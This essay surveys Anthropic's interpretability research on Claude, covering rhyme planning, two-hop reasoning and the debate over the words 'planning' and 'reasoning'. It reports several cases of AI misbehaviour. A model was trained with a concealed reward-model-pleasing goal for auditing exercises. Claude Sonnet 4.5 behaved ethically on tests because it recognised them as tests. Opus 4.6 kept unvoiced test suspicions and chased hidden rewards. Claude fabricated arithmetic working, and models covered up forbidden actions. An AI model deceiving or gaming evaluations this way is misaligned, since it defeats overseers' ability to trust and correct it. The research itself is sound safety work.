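# How safety researchers, skeptics and the press read Anthropic's claims that Claude plans and reasons

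## What Anthropic's experiments on Claude found

Claude is a family of large language models made by the AI company Anthropic. In March 2025 the company's interpretability team, which studies how such models work internally, published two papers. One described a method for tracing the steps between a prompt and a model's answer, and the other applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model released in October 2024. Most of the later argument was about two of the case studies. In one, Claude appeared to pick a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it. In the other, it appeared to answer a geography question using an intermediate fact that it never wrote down. Safety researchers, skeptics and journalists drew different conclusions from these results.

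### The method

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers, and the last layer outputs a probability for every possible next token. Inside each layer, a component called attention moves information between positions in the text, and then artificial neurons process the information at each position. When researchers say a model reasons "in its head", they mean work that happens during these passes through the layers, with nothing written out.

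Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that tend to appear with one recognisable concept, such as "rabbit" or "Texas". The researchers found these features using a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the model's neuron banks that expresses their computation in features. It was trained to reproduce the neurons' output closely while using few features at once. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Researchers label a feature by reading passages of text on which it is active, so the labels are interpretations.

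A model with the transcoder in place of its neurons is called a replacement model, and it only approximates the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on method, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that with their largest transcoder for a small research model, the replacement's top choice of next token matched the original's on half of a set of test prompts that excluded easy cases. To study a particular prompt, the team adds correction terms for the transcoder's errors and copies the attention patterns from the original. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output, though it may compute it differently.

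The researchers use the patched version to draw an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Each arrow's weight is the activity of the feature at its tail multiplied by the strength of the connection. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so software prunes the weak ones. The researchers then sort related features by hand into groups with names like "say a capital". The graph shows what information attention carried from one position to another, but not why the model attended to one position rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues found that this omission made the graph essentially useless on many prompts.

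The graph describes a stand-in for Claude, so it supplies only hypotheses about Claude itself. The team tested these by steering, which means suppressing or adding a feature inside Claude to see how its output changes. If "Texas" features lead Claude to "Austin", suppressing them should disrupt that answer. The team fixed its labels and groups before measuring the results, which guards against renaming a feature to suit the outcome. The tests are crude, however. *Circuit Tracing* reports that the researchers usually steered a whole group at once, tried several layers, and used the layer with the largest effect. Steering also guarantees some of the internal effects in advance, so Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the words Claude produces.

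### The planned rhyme

The researchers asked Claude for a rhyming couplet and gave it the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". When they took the most likely token at each step, Claude added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could improvise such a line, writing without regard for the rhyme and choosing a rhyming word only at the end, or it could plan the line by choosing candidate endings first and then writing to fit them.

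The researchers expected the model to improvise. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, adds that they had set out to show that it did not plan ahead. This makes the result somewhat more credible, since they were not looking for evidence of planning.

Anthropic's researchers found features for possible rhymes active on the line break after "grab it", before Claude had written any of the second line. In their graph, features on the word "it" activated features for its rhyming sound, which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" on the line break. These in turn fed features at the end of the second line that push Claude to say "rabbit". The researchers use "forward planning" to describe representing possible endings before writing the line, and they call the line break the "newline planning site".

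Anthropic's researchers then altered Claude's internal features to see how its choice of rhyme changed. Given the second line up to "His hunger was like a starving", Claude assigned "rabbit" a probability of 81% and "habit" 19%. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the newline raised "habit" to 95%. Suppressing the features for the rhyming sound introduced animals that do not rhyme, such as "jaguar" and "cobra", and replacing them with features for an "ee" sound introduced "chimpanzee".

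A test of the last word alone cannot show that a plan shapes the line, so the team also let Claude write the whole second line afresh, with 500 samples for each condition. The figures in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* give these shares for the final word:

| Steering at the newline | Commonest final words |
|---|---|
| None | "habit" 34%, "it" 34%, "rabbit" 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | "it" 44%, "habit" 26% |
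| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", add "green" | "green" 73% |

The "green" result is the more impressive one because Claude wrote lines that led sensibly to "green", a word that does not rhyme with "grab it" and that it had no reason to choose. In the "rabbit" experiment, suppression reduced "rabbit" endings to 2%, but "habit" also became less common, while lines ending in "it" became more common. The usual retelling, in which Claude switches from "rabbit" to "habit", fits the single most likely line better than it fits Claude's output as a whole. The interventions were also strong, with suppression at ten times the features' ordinary strength in the negative direction. Steering that hard shows that these features can control the ending, but it is weaker evidence about how much they control it without intervention.

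The intervention worked only at the newline. The team tried it at each token position in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green", to check whether adding "green" anywhere would eventually make Claude say it, in which case the newline would have no special role.

The planned word also influenced earlier words in the line. When the team drew a graph for the earlier word "like", the same "rabbit" features appeared in it, and they promoted features for making a comparison. When the team suppressed "rabbit", Claude continued "His hunger was" with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". The team calls this backward planning, meaning that a chosen ending shapes the words that lead up to it. This is the rhyme result that is hardest to reconcile with pure improvisation, because an improvising model would not yet have chosen an ending when it wrote "like".

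To test more than a single couplet, Lindsey and colleagues took a random sample of 25 poems, injected "rabbit" and "green" as planned words, and reported that Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the few successes they printed follows a first line about grey clouds and falling rain. The "green" version ends "wet and green", but the "rabbit" version reads "Soft and slow like a timid hare". That is a miss by the stated measure, since "hare" is not the injected word. Including it may have been a slip, but the line hints that the injected feature carries the idea of a rabbit as well as the word. The test shows that a planned word can determine how a line ends in many poems once researchers inject it, but not how often Claude plans such a word unaided.

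The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated. For the other half, it does not claim to know whether the transcoder lacked a feature for the planned word or Claude did not plan.

The features on the newline seem to be the ordinary ones for "rabbit" and "habit", the same ones that respond when Claude reads about rabbits. Only their position and their later effects mark them as a plan. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a different tool, which translates internal activity into sentences. In a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, the tool's output gave "rabbit" as the intended rhyme ahead of time.

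### From Dallas to Austin

In the other case, Claude completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", to which it assigns a probability of 98%. A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital. Reaching an answer through an unstated intermediate fact is called two-hop reasoning. But Claude might have memorised the ending from a similar sentence in its training data. It would then need only a shortcut, a direct link from question to answer that skips Texas.

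The graph showed two strands of features that together raised the probability of "Austin". In one, "Dallas" features, with some help from "state" features, activated a group related to Texas. In the other, the word "capital" activated features that push Claude to name a capital city.

Steering supported this layout by showing that the strands can be altered separately, roughly as the graph predicts. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for saying a capital largely intact, and Claude responded with the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features for saying a capital made Claude complete the sentence with something that was not a capital.

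In the most telling test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features that represented California. They then returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones. Claude answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%, though the prompt still said Dallas. A memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" cannot explain that answer. Some part of Claude finds the capital of whichever state is represented at that point.

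The same trick worked with other places. Features for Georgia gave "Atlanta", British Columbia gave "Victoria", China gave "Beijing", and the Byzantine Empire gave "Constantinople". The features for the three places outside the United States had to be amplified to eight times their normal level, compared with two times for the American states. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that those features fit less naturally into a mechanism that was processing an American state.

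The graph also contained direct links from "Dallas" features to "Austin", and the researchers state that two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning on this prompt. Claude seems to have both reasoned and remembered. The proportion is harder to tell, partly because the tool used to make the graph, a cross-layer transcoder, tends to collapse a chain of similar steps into one. In a comparison by Ameisen and colleagues, who explain this limitation, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a kind that handles each layer separately. A direct arrow on the graph may therefore stand for several steps in Claude. The swap is stronger evidence, since the researchers carried it out on Claude itself and observed the effect on its answer.

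### The limits the authors set

The attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and the paper's examples come from that quarter. The team calls them a biased sample, shaped by what its tools can see, and says that even in these cases it describes only a small fraction of what the model does. It offers the examples as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism occurs at least once, and makes no claim about how often. The team suspects that similar mechanisms operate elsewhere but says it cannot guarantee it.

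That caution is in tension with the claim in the paper's introduction that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate reasoning steps internally. The paper's examples show that Haiku can do this, but they don't establish that it does so routinely. Collecting enough cases to establish that would also have been slow. Anthropic estimated that each prompt took a few hours of human effort, even if it was only tens of words long.

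*Circuit Tracing* also reports that when researchers make the same change in the stand-in and the model, the effects one layer later are reasonably similar, but the discrepancies compound over further layers. A short stretch of a graph is therefore a better guide to the real model than a long chain. Most of the support for longer chains, such as the one from the sound of "grab it" to the end of the next line, has to come from steering.

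The arguments since March 2025 have been about whether Claude's choice of a word in advance is evidence about its goals, and whether "planning" and "reasoning" are the right names for what the team saw. The remaining dispute is over how far findings from two examples, one involving the word "rabbit" and the other a state capital, apply to language models in general.

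## Safety researchers on internal goals and auditing

AI safety researchers had two reasons to care whether Claude plans its rhymes. If Claude chooses a rhyming word in advance and writes towards it, that might be a small, visible case of a language model with a goal. And if researchers can detect the word before Claude writes it, they might also be able to detect a goal that a model keeps hidden. These claims are separate, because a tool could be useful for auditing models even if a planned rhyme is no evidence about goals.

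### From a planned rhyme to a goal

Lindsey and colleagues themselves encouraged readers to interpret their findings in terms of goals. They wrote that the rhyme example "contains the signatures of planning", and that models use representations of future goals "to select for goal-maximizing behavior".

They based that second remark on the rhyme and on a maths problem in which Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23423, which it cannot work out directly, by 5. The user said they had got 4 as the final answer. The attribution graph showed Claude working backwards from that hint, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, Claude's written working changed to arrive at the new one. A wrong hint did not change Claude's final answer on a problem it could do, the square root of 0.64.

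This wording matters because of an older worry about mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. Training is also a search, for a network that scores well, and the result may usually be a collection of good habits. But a network that has learned to search for ways to reach a goal could pursue it competently in situations its developers never tried, and the goal might not be the one they intended. Developers mostly judge systems by behaviour, and a system with the wrong goal could behave well in training as long as that served its goal. So these researchers are interested in signs that ordinary training produces internal targets, even when the target is only a rhyme word such as "rabbit".

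Some people in the field are unconvinced, replying that planning ahead can be purely epistemic, meaning that it is part of predicting well and not a sign of agency. A language model first learns by predicting text that people wrote, and people who write couplets often have a rhyme in mind before they reach the end of the line. A good predictor would guess that word early and use the guess to predict the words leading up to it. On this view, the "rabbit" features on the line break are a forecast of the word that will end the line.

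Lindsey and colleagues argue that Claude does more than forecast its own output, because it considers several endings and because pushing it towards one of them changes what it writes. I think this argument is weaker than it looks, because a forecast could have the same effects. A model that predicts a line will end in "green" should also predict different earlier words than if it predicted another ending, so changing its forecast should change the whole line. The experiments rule out only a forecast that has no effect on what the model writes.

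To tell the two readings apart, researchers would need to put an obstacle in Claude's way, for example by forcing an awkward word into the middle of the line. They could then see whether Claude returns to its planned ending or drops it for whatever now seems most likely. Even this result would be hard to interpret, since a pure predictor might predict that a determined poet would return to the planned ending. The objection applies less to Claude than to a pure predictor, because developers train chat models further by rewarding some answers over others.

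Research on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, uses a stricter standard for planning. A network must evaluate several plans and compare how good they are. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to compare where different routes lead.

The rhyme result meets part of that standard. Claude has more than one candidate ending in advance, and the candidates affect what it writes. The carrot in the first line presumably favours "rabbit", which is a kind of preference, though a simple association between carrots and rabbits could produce it. But the candidates are single words rather than whole plans, and the experiments do not show Claude working out what line each would produce and comparing the results, which is the part that would most resemble a mesa-optimizer.

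The same paper that describes Claude planning rhymes also describes a case in which Claude apparently did not plan ahead. A prompt tricked it into spelling out "BOMB" from the first letters of other words. The graph suggested that Claude assembled the word piece by piece without first representing it as a whole, so it could not recognise the request as harmful until it had written the word.

### A goal that researchers planted

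The better evidence about goals comes from a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers at Anthropic had deliberately given the goal of pleasing reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to act on 47 of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also became more likely to act on biases from the list that it hadn't been trained to follow, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models as well as a set of habits.

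In a blind exercise, Anthropic gave four teams this model and a sample of its training data without telling them what was wrong. After the teams had investigated freely, Anthropic asked them to explain what caused one of the 52 behaviours.

Lindsey and colleagues already knew about the planted goal and wanted to see how it operated inside the model. They found a feature for the reward-model biases described in the invented study. In ordinary text, it was active almost only where the study or its biases came up. But when the researchers laid out 100 short questions and statements as dialogues between a human and an assistant, it was active in all 100, whatever the subject. Without the dialogue format, it was active in only one, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and one of the listed biases concerns poems.

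The researchers then suppressed this feature and several related ones. One bias that the model had never been trained to act on favored poems that end with a "meta" verse about the poem itself. Suppression cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to about 12%. In another case, the model listed some top law schools and then told the user to call the emergency services about any crime (42% of 50 samples) or to vote (56%). Suppression reduced these figures to 6% and 0%.

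The chocolate example was less clear-cut. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the push towards that word came from direct links between recipes and chocolate, which bypassed the bias features, but suppressing those features still changed the answer to "vegetables". So the model had both a habit and a goal that favoured the same answer, much as Claude had both a shortcut and a two-step route to "Austin".

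This is much closer than the rhyme to what safety researchers mean by a goal. A planned rhyme lasts for a line, while the bias features were active in every dialogue the team tried and influenced behaviour that no one had directly trained. The experiment shows what a goal can look like once someone has put it in a model, but it is no evidence that ordinary training produces such goals.

### What an audit can promise

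The result shows that researchers can sometimes find a motive that a model has learned to conceal. But Lindsey and colleagues warned against exaggerating their method's readiness, because there was a very significant chance that it would miss the computation that mattered for safety. In a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), they thought finding no problem would justify only a "very modest update" against the hypothesis that the model is dangerous.

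An audit of this kind can provide much stronger evidence that a model has a problem than that it doesn't. If an auditor finds features for deceiving the user and shows by steering that they change the model's answers, that is good evidence of a problem, even if the tool cannot see most of what the model does. If the auditor finds nothing, it is just as plausible that the tool missed a problem as that there was none.

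In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2025), argued that developers cannot meaningfully predict dangerous behaviour, such as deception and power-seeking, in systems they do not understand, and so struggle to rule it out. The same opacity makes it hard to find definitive evidence that the risks are real, and therefore hard to rally support for dealing with them. Amodei concluded that people will have to see inside models much more clearly than they can now. This argument supports the need for better interpretability tools, but it gives no reason to think they will arrive in time or ever be complete enough to rule anything out.

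By the end of 2025, another leading group, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team would instead work directly on problems that stand in the way of AI going well, and measure its progress by experiment.

One of their examples came from Anthropic, whose alignment tests showed that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. When Anthropic's researchers identified a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponded to awareness of being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to roughly 8%. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic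 Interpretability*, Nanda listed this among the cases that had influenced the team's thinking.

The 8% may not match how often Sonnet 4.5 behaves this way in ordinary use, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness, but it was enough to show that the 0% was misleading. The researchers could show this by subtracting a single direction, without a diagram of how Sonnet 4.5 reached its decisions.

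### Translating activity into sentences

Anthropic's attribution graphs had a more practical drawback for auditors. Trained researchers still had to interpret the graphs carefully, as Anthropic later acknowledged. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool whose output anyone can read.

A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. One receives a snapshot of that model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and writes a short description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers. The idea is that the second model can do this only if the description carries real information about the activity. The researchers first train both models on summaries of text, so that the descriptions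 start out readable, and then train them together to make the reconstruction more accurate. After training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activity.

This training does not directly reward a description for being true, and many descriptions contain falsehoods. For the rabbit couplet, the tool quoted "Here is a verse that's short and sweet" as an earlier line, but that line was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than specific details, and that claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the text the model had read. No such check exists for claims about what the model was thinking, which are the ones an auditor cares about.

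The tool's most convincing result in the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 was a lead that the team could check by other means. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. According to the tool's descriptions, the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was "really" Russian well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked.

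The team also used the tool to look for cases where Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not say so. They sampled 50 points in each response and flagged the response if any of the tool's descriptions mentioned a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were flagged, and on seven of those the model never voiced a suspicion. In a control set of 50 transcripts of people using Claude for programming, two were flagged, both conversations about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the tool was detecting real suspicion.

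But the tool can also miss suspicions that the model states outright, which makes it harder to rely on when it finds nothing. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the tool detected Opus 4.6's suspicion that it was being tested less often than the model wrote it down. The 50 sampled points covered only a small part of each long response, and even descriptions taken right beside the written suspicion did not mention it.

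Another experiment examined what drives a model's behaviour. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while hidden instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though the descriptions of its internal activity did. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in those descriptions, used the second model to turn the edit into a change in internal activity, and applied that change to Opus 4.6. It became much more likely to give an odd number, as the user had asked. This resembles the "green" experiment with the rhyme, except that the researchers changed the model's representation of what it would gain and left it to choose the number. I think this is better evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the poem, although it is a toy case and the model's behaviour on this prompt was brittle.

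Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave an AI agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, different sets of tools to investigate the model with the planted goal. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with sparse autoencoders, another tool that breaks internal activity into features, but only when the autoencoders' training text included the invented Oxford documents. That raises a doubt about the original finding too, because the transcoder that Lindsey and colleagues used was also trained on those documents. An auditor looking for an unknown goal would not know which documents to include.

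This time, the researchers trained both tools on generic text. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could identify the root cause even without access to the training data. They typically got the model to show an odd behaviour, then read descriptions that tied it to known reward-model biases.

Earlier work contributed to the success. The team read the model's activity at a layer just before its midpoint, where Lindsey and colleagues had already located the bias feature. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor facing an unfamiliar model would have no earlier paper to guide the choice of layer. And when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, it often found the invented study almost at once, and the new tool added nothing.

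### The change of priorities

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey, the first author of the 2025 paper, wrote that Anthropic's team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the previous year, it had turned towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. That work includes monitoring models for misaligned thinking that they do not write down, and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. The team still does some basic research on how models think.

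This is partly because models have become harder to supervise by reading what they write. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. In 2025, it was a curiosity that a model could infer Texas from Dallas without writing the step down, but the same ability in a much stronger model means that more of its thinking can be detected only with tools that inspect its internals.

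Models had also begun to cause real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators needed to know quickly what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is a narrower question than how the whole model works.

Some researchers are still trying to understand models in detail. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that most neurons are understandable as they are, even in very large models. If so, auditors might not need a trained substitute such as a transcoder, which introduces errors. There is some practical support for this hypothesis. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part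 2*, found that single neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in models that researchers had modified. However, the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

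## Skeptics and the press on the words "planning" and "reasoning"

Most people who heard about Claude's planned rhyme read Anthropic's summary or a news story, where the claim was stronger than in the paper. In the paper, Lindsey and colleagues wrote that Claude "displays signs of forward planning". In its summary for general readers, Anthropic wrote that Claude "will plan what it will say many words ahead". The technology news site VentureBeat wrote in its headline that AI "secretly plans ahead and sometimes lies". The skeptics' objections apply even to the paper's wording, the mildest of the three, because it includes the word "planning".

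### From the paper to the headlines

Anthropic strengthened the claim about planning before the press did. Its post lists three findings and hedges two, saying that Claude "sometimes" thinks in a conceptual space shared between languages and "on occasion" makes up an argument to agree with the user. It says without a hedge that Claude plans "many words" ahead, though the team had found features for planned words in only about half of the poems it investigated. "Many words" is also generous for a plan that reaches seven words ahead, from the line break to "rabbit".

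The Dallas example changed in a similar way. In the paper, two-step reasoning exists alongside a memorised shortcut, but in the post Claude combines facts "rather than regurgitating a memorized response". VentureBeat drew the same contrast. People who read only the post or VentureBeat would not have learned that memory probably contributed to the answer too.

The word "lies" in VentureBeat's headline comes from the maths problems. Claude claimed to have calculated a cosine, but the researchers found no sign of the calculation inside the model. Anthropic called this "bullshitting", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of giving an answer without caring whether it is true. Frankfurt distinguishes this from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Claude may also be unable to report how it does arithmetic. The researchers found that it adds 36 and 59 by combining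 a rough estimate of the sum with a precise calculation of the last digit, but when they asked how it got 95, it described carrying the 1. VentureBeat's article explained the cosine case accurately, but its headline was much stronger.

In the Fortune article *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, Kahn (2025) also wrote that Claude could lie about its reasoning to please a user. Kahn got one case backwards, reporting that Claude invents its working on easy questions. Anthropic reported that Claude invented its working for a hard cosine problem, while its working for an easy problem, the square root of 0.64, was genuine. Kahn still included more of the technical limits than the other journalists did.

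Perrigo wrote in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* that researchers could replay Claude's activity "in perfect HD", with every computational step visible. That is true of the raw numbers inside the model, but the researchers could recover only some of the features and circuits that explain them. Perrigo quoted Anthropic's admission of this near the end of the article.

| Limit mentioned | Anthropic (post) | VentureBeat | Perrigo (TIME) | Kahn (Fortune) |
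|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method captures only part of the computation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Each analysis takes a lot of human work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The method works through an approximation of Claude | In part | No | No | Yes |
| The method does not capture shifts in attention | No | No | No | Yes |
| The method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | No | No | No | No |
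| Planned words appeared in about half of the poems | No | No | No | No |

With "in part", Anthropic warns that some of the mechanisms might be artifacts of its tools. All four accounts mentioned the method's limited reach and the effort it requires, but none gave the figures for how often the researchers found planning or how often they found any clear mechanism.

### Whether the words add anything

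Some skeptics accept the experiments but reject the vocabulary. In *On the puzzling behavior of generative AIs*, an essay that synthesises a discussion with ChatGPT, the anthropologist Paul Jorion called Anthropic's case studies rich and rigorous but its interpretations awkward and anthropomorphic. In Jorion's view, training on poetry has taught Claude where rhymes tend to fall and which ones suit the topic, and the model generates candidate continuations, scores them against those constraints and selects the best fit. Calling this thinking ahead, on his account, implies deliberation that no experiment supports. Anthropic invites the criticism by writing that Claude writes the line "with these plans in mind".

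But Jorion's alternative, in which Claude generates several continuations, scores them and picks the best, is itself planning by most technical standards, including the strict one from the Sokoban research. Lindsey and colleagues did not show Claude comparing whole lines in this way, so Jorion credits it with more than they did. Jorion also argues that Claude is only minimising its prediction errors. That may explain why training produced a mechanism for rhymes, but it doesn't explain what the mechanism does.

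Jorion does not deny that machines can think, but disagrees about which vocabulary should describe both machines and people. Jorion ends the essay by arguing that language models and people both think with neural networks, and that human behaviour would also benefit from a statistical explanation.

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott proposed a way to test such vocabulary, in a passage quoted by Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He complained of "wishful mnemonics", as when a programmer names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" and so assumes what still needs to be proved. He advised calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone is still convinced that it does some part of understanding.

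The rhyme result does fairly well on this test. If the features on the line break were called G0034, they would still be active before the line begins, alongside competing features, and changing them would still change both the line's ending and the words before it. Lindsey and colleagues based their use of "planning" on these findings, which make sense without the word. The neutral name does remove the other things that "planning" suggests, such as that Claude weighed its options or wanted to end on the word "rabbit".

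Joshua Batson, who co-wrote the paper, told VentureBeat that the work was turning "almost philosophical questions", such as whether models plan or only regurgitate, into "concrete scientific inquiries". That is fair once someone has defined planning, but that definition can't come from the experiments.

Steering shows that the "rabbit" features do not merely reflect a decision that Claude makes elsewhere, because editing them changed the line. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares a passive record of that kind to a scoreboard, which can be edited without changing the game. Steering leaves open whether the features are a plan or a forecast that Claude then follows. For a system whose only actions are words, a prediction of its own output that then shapes the output functions much like a plan. The difference matters mainly to people who want to infer goals from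 the features.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2026) raises a more practical worry. It documents the growing use of human terms across hundreds of thousands of research articles and argues that the assumptions behind them, though often useful, can narrow research. One of these assumptions is that a model must use natural language to reason. Anthropic's Dallas result is evidence against this, even though the company described the result in very human terms.

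### What the words mean in AI research

Subbarao Kambhampati, a researcher at Arizona State University with a background in planning algorithms, applies a stricter standard. In that field, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. The planner has to work out what each action would change and which actions would then be possible. The names of the objects shouldn't matter, so researchers can test a planner by replacing familiar names with arbitrary ones without changing the problem's structure.

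In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024), Kambhampati called language models "n-gram models on steroids", after an old kind of program that predicts each word from the few before it. According to *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, DAIR.AI's summary of the essay, Kambhampati calls what the models do instead of planning "universal approximate retrieval". As part of the evidence, the summary reports that the models' performance on PlanBench, a set of planning problems, collapsed when researchers disguised the problems. Retrieval would fail in this way because a disguised problem resembles little that the model has seen.

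By Kambhampati's standard, the rhyme is not planning, because nobody disguised the task and Claude could have remembered a pair such as "grab it" and "rabbit" from existing verse. The best evidence against this objection is the "green" experiment, in which Claude wrote a line that led to an unrelated ending. But the line was only a few words long, and it is hard to get stuck while writing a line of verse. Lindsey and colleagues did not claim to have met Kambhampati's standard, but when Anthropic wrote in its post that models "may think on much longer horizons", it encouraged readers to imagine something closer to it.

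Disguising the names would be an unfair test of the Dallas question, since answering it requires knowing what Dallas is. A skeptic can instead say that both steps are memories, one of where Dallas is and one of the capital of Texas. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist interviewed for IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, saw no conflict between memory and reasoning and spoke of "internal reasoning structures that look a lot like associative memory". Chaining two memories is a minimal case of reasoning if the word only means reaching a conclusion through linked steps. The Dallas result shows much less if reasoning means applying a general procedure reliably to new problems. The swaps with California and other places suggest that the second step is fairly general, but it is still a single step.

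Models have since become much more capable, and Kambhampati's position has shifted somewhat. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, in one attempt. "We are in wondrous times," Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine, while maintaining that such models work by approximate retrieval. Kambhampati now places approximate retrieval between pattern matching and reasoning, though closer to pattern matching. The 2024 essay's view of what models can achieve is hard to defend, but its claim about how they achieve it is still disputed.

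Much of Kambhampati's recent criticism concerns the text that models write before they answer, often called a chain of thought. In 2025, Kambhampati's lab replaced a model's correct chains with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found that its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. The group argues in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* that calling this text "thoughts" is dangerous because it confuses people about how the models work.

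Anthropic's cosine example supports that criticism, since Claude's written working did not match its computation. But Kambhampati also doubts that there is any real chain of thought for the text to describe, and the unwritten step through Texas is a small counterexample. Finding a two-link chain in one model is still far from explaining how a model proves a theorem.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta that discussing what models can do is more productive than discussing why they can do it. Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute, replied in effect that people need models to be right for the right reasons to trust them. Her point explains why the words "planning" and "reasoning" matter outside philosophy. Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing how a model found it, but where answers are harder to check, people depend much more on the process that produced them.

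### The "global workspace"

In July 2026, the same dispute broke out over a stronger term when Anthropic announced that Claude has a small set of internal patterns, the "J-space", that works like a global workspace. In global workspace theory, which comes from neuroscience, the brain's specialist systems mostly work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that many of them can read.

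*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes how the researchers found these patterns. They used a Jacobian, a table of how much a small change in each number inside the model would shift each number in its final layer, at the same point in the text or later. They averaged this over a thousand prompts and got, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of activity that generally makes the model more likely to say that word. They then looked at what else the patterns did.

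Both 2025 findings reappeared. The researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, its answer changed from 8 to 6. When Claude wrote a couplet, the planned rhyme was in the J-space at the start of the line, and swapping it changed the whole line. Anthropic reported that with the contents of the J-space removed, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero.

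One experiment also bears on whether such patterns are only predictions. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses that Anthropic invited, describe a passage that implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The researchers asked Claude either to name the implied country or to name a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the earlier workspace layers barely affected Claude's ability to name France, but it made Claude fail to avoid the name about five times as often. If Claude needs a pattern to avoid saying "France", the pattern cannot be just a prediction that it will say "France". This result doesn't settle whether the same is true of planned rhymes.

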